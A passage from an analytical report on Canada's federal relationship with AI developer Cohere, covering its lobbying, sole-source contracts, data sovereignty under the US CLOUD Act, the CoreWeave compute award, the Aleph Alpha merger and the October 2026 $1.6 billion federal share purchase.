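Competitors could also reasonably complain about access. Hemmadi found in the official lobbying registry that Cohere's representatives had reported 45 communications with federal officials in 2025 by mid-September, 14 of them about procurement. Two in July were about updating the government's buying policies. One of the officials involved was the president of Shared Services, which gave Cohere its first contract in November. In September, after a cabinet retreat, Cohere contacted Carney's policy director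 and the chiefs of staff to three ministers, including Solomon. The company was also hiring its first Ottawa-based lobbyist, and the job advertisement mentioned "procurement strategy".

The lobbying has since increased. The *Cohere* page on Lobbied Canada, an unofficial website that republishes registry data, showed 144 communications over the year to about August 2026. It lists contacts on seven days in March 2026, the month of the two larger contracts, but not the subject of each. Such lobbying is legal and common among companies that sell to governments. The registry shows that Cohere was talking to the government about how it buys software while officials were deciding to buy Cohere's without competition, but not whether the lobbying changed any official's mind.

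### Whether the memorandum led to the contracts

In December 2025 Solomon told Hemmadi that the memoranda with Cohere and Coveo "are leading toward contracts". This is the best evidence that the government meant the Cohere memorandum as a first step towards buying. Shared Services had signed its first contract a month earlier, but this was not yet public.

The order of events fits Solomon's remark, but ISED may well have bought from Cohere without any encouragement from a minister. The department already knew the company's products from the May 2025 workshop, ParlBrief and its own tests of North, and it may have liked what it had tried for months. ISED also supports Solomon's work, so its officials probably knew what he thought of Cohere without the memorandum.

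The memorandum may have mattered more at Shared Services, where no earlier trial of Cohere's models is known. Lightbound, who co-signed the memorandum, is responsible for that department. Wells called the addition of Command A "a major milestone in delivering a sovereign, made-in-Canada AI capability", which is close to the language ministers had used in August. But the memorandum and the contract could both have resulted from Solomon's policy of championing Canadian companies. The memorandum probably made the purchases quicker and easier to defend inside the government, but there is no good evidence that they depended on it.

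### Public servants' jobs

Hemmadi reported in April 2026, in connection with the ISED deployment, that public-service unions had expressed concern about how the government's adoption of AI could affect their members' work and jobs. The government's standard reply, in the Shared Services briefing, is that AI "is meant to support the work of public servants, not replace them". The idea is that staff will spend less time on routine tasks and more on those that need judgement.

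According to the briefing, Shared Services plans to cut about 477 positions as part of a government-wide spending review, and it told 1,339 employees in January 2026 that they might be affected. It plans to save money partly through AI and automation. Overall, the review is meant to shrink the public service by 10 per cent from its 2023–24 peak. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the November 2026 federal budget set aside $1 billion for AI adoption in departments while keeping to that target.

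None of this shows that anyone has lost a job because of Cohere's software. The government had decided on the cuts before ISED bought North, and Shared Services attributes its savings to many other measures, from cancelling unused licences to closing old data centres. But a department with fewer staff will want its AI tools to do some of the work that former employees did, whether officials call that support or replacement.

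### Sales through other companies

Cohere can also reach federal users without a federal contract of its own. In October 2026 Thales Canada, part of a French defence group, announced that it would work with Cohere to bring AI agents into the Royal Canadian Navy's ship maintenance and support. The navy placed the order with Thales as a new task under an existing contract to support Arctic patrol vessels and supply ships. WebWire's *Thales and Cohere Reach New Milestone*, which reproduces the companies' press release, describes agents that will coordinate workflows and automate some support functions under human oversight. The release does not give the value of the order or Cohere's share of it.

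OpenText could provide a similar route into civilian departments. Shared Services approved it as one of the suppliers in the competition Cohere missed. In September 2026, the two companies announced a joint effort to sell AI to governments and regulated industries, according to TechNX's *OpenText, Cohere to bring AI to governments, regulated industries*. A department that bought AI through this effort would normally record OpenText as the vendor, just as the navy's contract is with Thales. Searching federal contract records for Cohere's name can therefore understate how much the government pays for its technology.

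## Whether buying from Cohere makes Canada's AI sovereign

At the signing in August 2025, Lightbound said the memorandum would help the government explore how "sovereign AI" could protect the country's digital sovereignty. Gomez promised sovereign products and noted that Cohere is headquartered in Canada. Solomon did not use the word "sovereign" in his statement in the Government of Canada release, but he saw "no better place" to find AI than "our own backyard". None of them defined sovereign AI.

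"Sovereign AI" can refer to several aims. A government may want its data stored in the country, or out of reach of foreign courts. It may want a supplier that Canadians own, a model that nobody abroad can alter or withdraw, or chips and data centres from domestic companies. Carney has leaned towards the broader meanings. In June 2026 he warned that foreign AI platforms could be turned against Canadians, according to ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). In October he said true sovereignty depended on Canada's ability to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms", which would take more than storing data in Canada.

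### Data storage and the CLOUD Act

The strongest argument for Cohere concerns where data is stored. A department can install Command A on approved computers in Canada and use it without sending documents to Cohere. An open model from Meta or Mistral, installed the same way, would protect the documents just as well, so this advantage has little to do with Cohere being Canadian. Buying from Cohere also hasn't kept foreign suppliers out of the public service, since CANChat offers American models too.

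Data stored in Canada can still be subject to American law. The US CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018 covers companies within American jurisdiction that offer the public communications services, or storage and processing over a network. When such a company receives a valid warrant or similar order, it must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in another country. A US prosecutor could therefore serve Microsoft with a warrant for files on a server in Toronto. Microsoft could challenge the warrant, but the server's location would not be enough to defeat it.

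Whether the act could reach federal data through Cohere depends on how a department uses Cohere's products. Cohere has offices and does business in the United States, so an American court might well decide it has jurisdiction over the company. If a department sent its documents to a service that Cohere hosts, Cohere would probably hold data that a warrant could cover. If the department ran the model itself and gave Cohere no access, Cohere would have no documents to hand over. Remote access for Cohere's support engineers would make this less clear, so a careful department would restrict it in the contract.

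Sovereignty also depends on who owns the computers. Federal departments rent some of theirs from approved American cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. If a department ran Command A on one of those clouds, an American prosecutor could serve a legal demand on the cloud company instead of Cohere. Encryption helps protect stored files if only the department has the keys, but a model normally has to process text in readable form.

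### CoreWeave and the $240 million award

Training a new model takes far more computing power than running a finished one, and Cohere depends heavily on American companies for training. In early 2025, it was not training any of its models in Canada. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan* that Frosst said the company could not get the necessary computing power in the country, and that it had previously used US infrastructure from Google and others.

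The federal award of up to $240 million was meant to change that. It helps pay for a $725 million project in which Cohere buys computing power at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Cohere is the anchor tenant, the large customer whose commitment makes the centre worth building. CoreWeave, a cloud company based in New Jersey, builds and operates the centre, according to *Strategic Response Fund*, a public statement by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The award is a "partially conditionally repayable contribution", so Cohere may have to pay some of it back. The agreement runs until April 2049, according to the department's grants record, *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*.

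Canadian data centre companies objected. Geoff Gordon, chief executive of Denvr Dataworks, a cloud company in Calgary, said he was profoundly disappointed that federal money would "flow to a US company, which is just ridiculous." Frosst replied that he hoped Canadian companies would someday offer the same kind of infrastructure, and said Cohere had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. A senior federal official told Hemmadi that the choice had been Cohere's, that the deal would probably be a one-off, and that later awards were more likely to go to projects with Canadian suppliers.

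Gordon had a point, though the award did have some benefits for Canada. The Government of Canada (2025) justified it partly by the extra capacity that other Canadian AI companies can rent in the new centre. The official who spoke to Hemmadi also wanted Cohere, which is "very vocal about their Canadianness", to stay rooted in the country. But ISED's claim that the project would reduce "reliance on foreign infrastructure" is true only if "foreign" refers to location, because the operator is still American and subject to the CLOUD Act.

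The government has since adopted a stricter standard that CoreWeave would not meet. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* that Solomon announced a $1 billion fund in November 2026. The fund would cover up to 80 per cent of the eligible computing costs of companies that buy from Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled providers. To qualify, a provider must be incorporated in Canada, have "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", and run its computers and store and process data within the country. The Cambridge data centre would fail on ownership alone. Geist (2026) argued in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* that even this test falls short on data sovereignty. The test applies to companies that rent out computing power and not to model developers, so Cohere does not have to pass it.

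Replacing CoreWeave with a Canadian operator would not have removed the dependence on Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI. Gomez said the data centre would use Nvidia's latest chips, and Nvidia is also an investor in CoreWeave, according to The Logic. Nvidia owns part of Cohere as well. Canada has few alternatives to Nvidia. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) names two chip designers, Taalas and Tenstorrent, as examples of Canadian AI companies lost to acquisition or to the United States. If the United States restricted chip exports to Canada, departments could keep using Command A on the computers already installed, but Cohere would have trouble training the models meant to succeed it.

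### *The Walrus* on Palantir and the copyright suit

Sobowale (2025) also began by criticizing Cohere's choice of CoreWeave, in *Cohere Is Canada’s Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?*, an article in the Canadian magazine *The Walrus*. Sobowale pointed out that the federal award had not required Cohere to choose a Canadian supplier, and named two candidates: ThinkOn, which stores federal data, and Cerio, which works on energy-efficient data centres. Sobowale acknowledged that neither used the same technology as CoreWeave, and concluded that Cohere had probably preferred quick results to a long-term bet on Canadian companies. That choice was understandable for a company trying to keep up with much richer rivals, but the public was paying for a third of the project.

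The article also discussed Cohere's relationship with Palantir, a US data analytics company that works for American military and intelligence agencies. At a 2024 conference, a Cohere representative described building custom models for Palantir's customers but did not name them. Critics object to Palantir mainly because of its work for US immigration enforcement, which includes a $30 million contract in 2025 to track people who overstay their visas or leave voluntarily. Frosst said he was unfamiliar with Palantir's work and was comfortable with any company using Cohere's technology if it followed the terms of use. Those terms forbid using it to create weapons or distribute harmful material.

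Sobowale conceded that Palantir's actions do not directly implicate Cohere. The companies' relationship is a fair reason to ask what Cohere is willing to sell and to whom, and Frosst's answer was not very reassuring. But the relationship does not show that Palantir has access to Canadian government data or any say over Cohere's models. The argument about Palantir is weaker on sovereignty than the one about CoreWeave.

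The third part of the critique concerned a lawsuit that fourteen publishers, including the *Toronto Star*, Condé Nast and Forbes, filed against Cohere in the United States in 2025. They accused the company of using their articles to train AI without permission, and its systems of generating fake articles attributed to them. Josh Gartner, Cohere's communications director, called the suit "misguided and frivolous", and the company asked the court to dismiss it. The court refused on 13 November 2025, four days before the article appeared. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether Cohere had broken the law.

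Sobowale worried that the case could cast doubt on the integrity of the government's chosen supplier if it went ahead, and that a dismissal would have raised the question of how to hold AI companies accountable. The second worry is less convincing, because a court that dismisses a bad claim has still examined it. The more direct risk for Canada is that an American judge could rule against the way Cohere trained models that federal departments rely on. The suit also shows that Cohere already has to answer to US courts on some matters, though jurisdiction in a copyright case does not guarantee that a warrant under the CLOUD Act would succeed.

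The article ended by noting that Canada had no national AI legislation. Sobowale suggested following the European Union's AI Act, which the article says protects copyright and privacy. The act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, but Europe's main privacy rules are in a separate law. Similar rules would give Canada more power over every AI supplier, including those it could not realistically own.

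### Control and quality of the model

A department that installs Command A has its own working copy, which Cohere cannot change remotely unless the department lets it. The owner of a hosted model, by contrast, can alter or retire it for everyone. However, the department may use its copy only while it has a licence, and Shared Services' first licence lasted one year. An open model with a permissive licence gives users more lasting control because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

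A Canadian developer adds the ability to make new models. If American companies stopped serving Canada, by choice or on the US government's orders, departments could keep using the open models they had, but these would slowly go out of date. Cohere could keep improving its own models as long as it had chips. It also has a commercial reason to care about French and about Canadian security requirements, which are minor concerns for a company in California.

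Canada gives up more for that independence if Cohere's models are worse than the alternatives. Cohere's own 2025 comparison with GPT-4o is too old to show whether they are. CANChat's guidelines, which sent staff to GPT-5 for multi-step problems, show that officials did not consider Cohere's model the best at everything. Carney's office said in October that new capital would allow Cohere to build "far more advanced models", which suggests that the government also saw room for improvement. An independent test of the current models on federal tasks, in both official languages, would measure the gap in quality better than this evidence does. A somewhat weaker model may summarise meetings well enough, but the difference could matter more when agents carry out long tasks with little supervision.

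### Aleph Alpha and the question of ownership

Cohere became less exclusively Canadian in 2026. In April it announced a merger with the German AI company Aleph Alpha (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). The exact date the merger took effect is unclear. On 29 October Cohere was still "in the final steps" of acquiring Aleph Alpha, according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026), but four days later *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that the two had "recently merged".

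Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, was a major investor in Aleph Alpha and is now leading Cohere's latest financing round. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that it had already committed US$600 million. The other investors in the round include Nvidia, the telephone company Bell's venture arm, the Canadian firm Inovia Capital, and Prosperity7 Ventures, owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco. Cohere has more than 60 investors, according to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026). It is hard to tell from such a list whether Canadians own most of the company.

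The importance of the German connection depends on what Canada wants to achieve. Carney announced the federal investment on the first day of a summit with the European Union, while he was trying to build an alliance of middle powers less dependent on the United States. A German shareholder with $840 million to spend is welcome for that purpose. Someone who wants the company under Canadian control has more reason to worry, especially if later funding rounds bring in larger foreign investors.

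### The federal investment of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 Carney announced that the government would buy shares in Cohere for up to $1.6 billion, in stages. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere promised in return:

- to keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters
- to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
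- to commit at least $1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- to invest in Canadian research partnerships and create opportunities for students and recent graduates
- to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

Cohere must report regularly on its progress. The government should gain some leverage by paying in stages, but it has not said which missed targets would stop a payment.

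Canadian incorporation and a head office in Toronto do not stop foreigners from owning the company. The published conditions add no limit on foreign ownership, although the government can already review foreign takeovers under the Investment Canada Act and block them on national security grounds. The conditions also do not require Canadian suppliers for the $1.7 billion of computing infrastructure, so Cohere could apparently meet the infrastructure condition with another data centre run by CoreWeave.

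Canada Development Investment Corporation, the federal Crown corporation that negotiated the deal, declined to reveal the terms, so the size of the federal stake is not public. Cohere is seeking up to $7 billion at a valuation of $35.7 billion, which appears to include the new money, because Bloomberg's figure of US$20.5 billion excludes it. At that valuation, $1.6 billion would buy roughly 4.5 per cent of the company. A stake that small would not give the government control unless it had negotiated special rights, such as a veto over a sale.

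It is also unclear how much of the stake the government owns so far. Cohere (2026) announced an "initial close" on 29 October, when a first group of investors had completed their part of the round. Its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that this included "most of it". Trinh described taxpayers as part-owners of Cohere in a headline by 1 November, but McIntyre still called the federal investment "planned" the next day. As of early December, neither the final close of the round nor the full federal payment is known to have happened.

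The investment is probably the federal government's largest ever in the shares of a single private technology company, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026). Technology leaders and nationalists welcomed it, while policy specialists questioned putting so much money into one company and venture capitalists wanted to know what control the government would get. In BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (2026), finance minister François-Philippe Champagne called Cohere "a poster child" for such investments, arguing that scale matters in strategic industries and that other countries support their own AI companies. Solomon wanted founders to know they did not have to leave Canada to succeed.

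The Conservatives questioned the deal but did not reject it outright. MP Adam Chambers was pleased for Cohere but doubted that it needed the government as a shareholder. He argued that if the terms were good, pension funds and other private investors should have supplied the money. Leslyn Lewis, the party's AI critic, asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own, what say they would have, and what would happen if someone bought the company or it failed to meet its commitments.

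Chambers's objection is serious, because Cohere had plenty of private investors. The best reply is that the government was also paying for promises that a pension fund would not have asked for, mainly to stay and build in Canada. That makes Lewis's questions more important, because the value of those promises depends on what happens if Cohere breaks them.

### The government as shareholder and customer

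Soltys quotes Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group with roots in the technology industry, as warning that Ottawa is becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of companies it supports.

As a customer, the government should want the best software at the lowest price and should drop Cohere if something better comes along, but as a shareholder it gains when Cohere's sales grow. The direct financial temptation to favour Cohere is small, because with a stake of about 4.5 per cent, the government would recover less than five cents of profit for every dollar it overpaid. The political temptation is greater. If ISED decided that North was not worth renewing, other buyers would notice, and the decision would embarrass the ministers who had just put up to $1.6 billion into the company. Competitors may also decide not to bid because they suspect they cannot win, particularly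 after the sole-source contracts.

Governments buy from companies they own, and they can limit the conflict of interest by separating ownership from purchasing. Canada has partly done this by having a Crown corporation negotiate the investment while departments buy the software. Open competitions and published evaluations would limit the conflict further, because outsiders could check whether Cohere had won contracts on merit.

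The same conflict has arisen over Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google. In September 2026 Carney appointed him to lead Digital Transformation Canada, the agency that is absorbing Shared Services. Pichette had been on Cohere's board and had worked at Inovia, one of its investors. In November 2025 he had urged the government to declare Cohere a national champion. *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that Conservative MPs questioned him about this on 19 November.

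Pichette said he had left the board when he took the job and had had no contact with Cohere since. He had known before his appointment that the government and Cohere were discussing an investment, but said he had no part in Inovia's decision to join the round. He planned "in the coming weeks" to put his Inovia holdings into a blind trust, whose managers would not tell him what they did with the holdings. He said he did not know whether Inovia still had a stake in Cohere, although the October announcement had named it as an investor. The agency's chief operating officer will make any decisions that involve Cohere. This formally keeps Pichette out of those decisions, but the chief operating officer presumably still reports to him.
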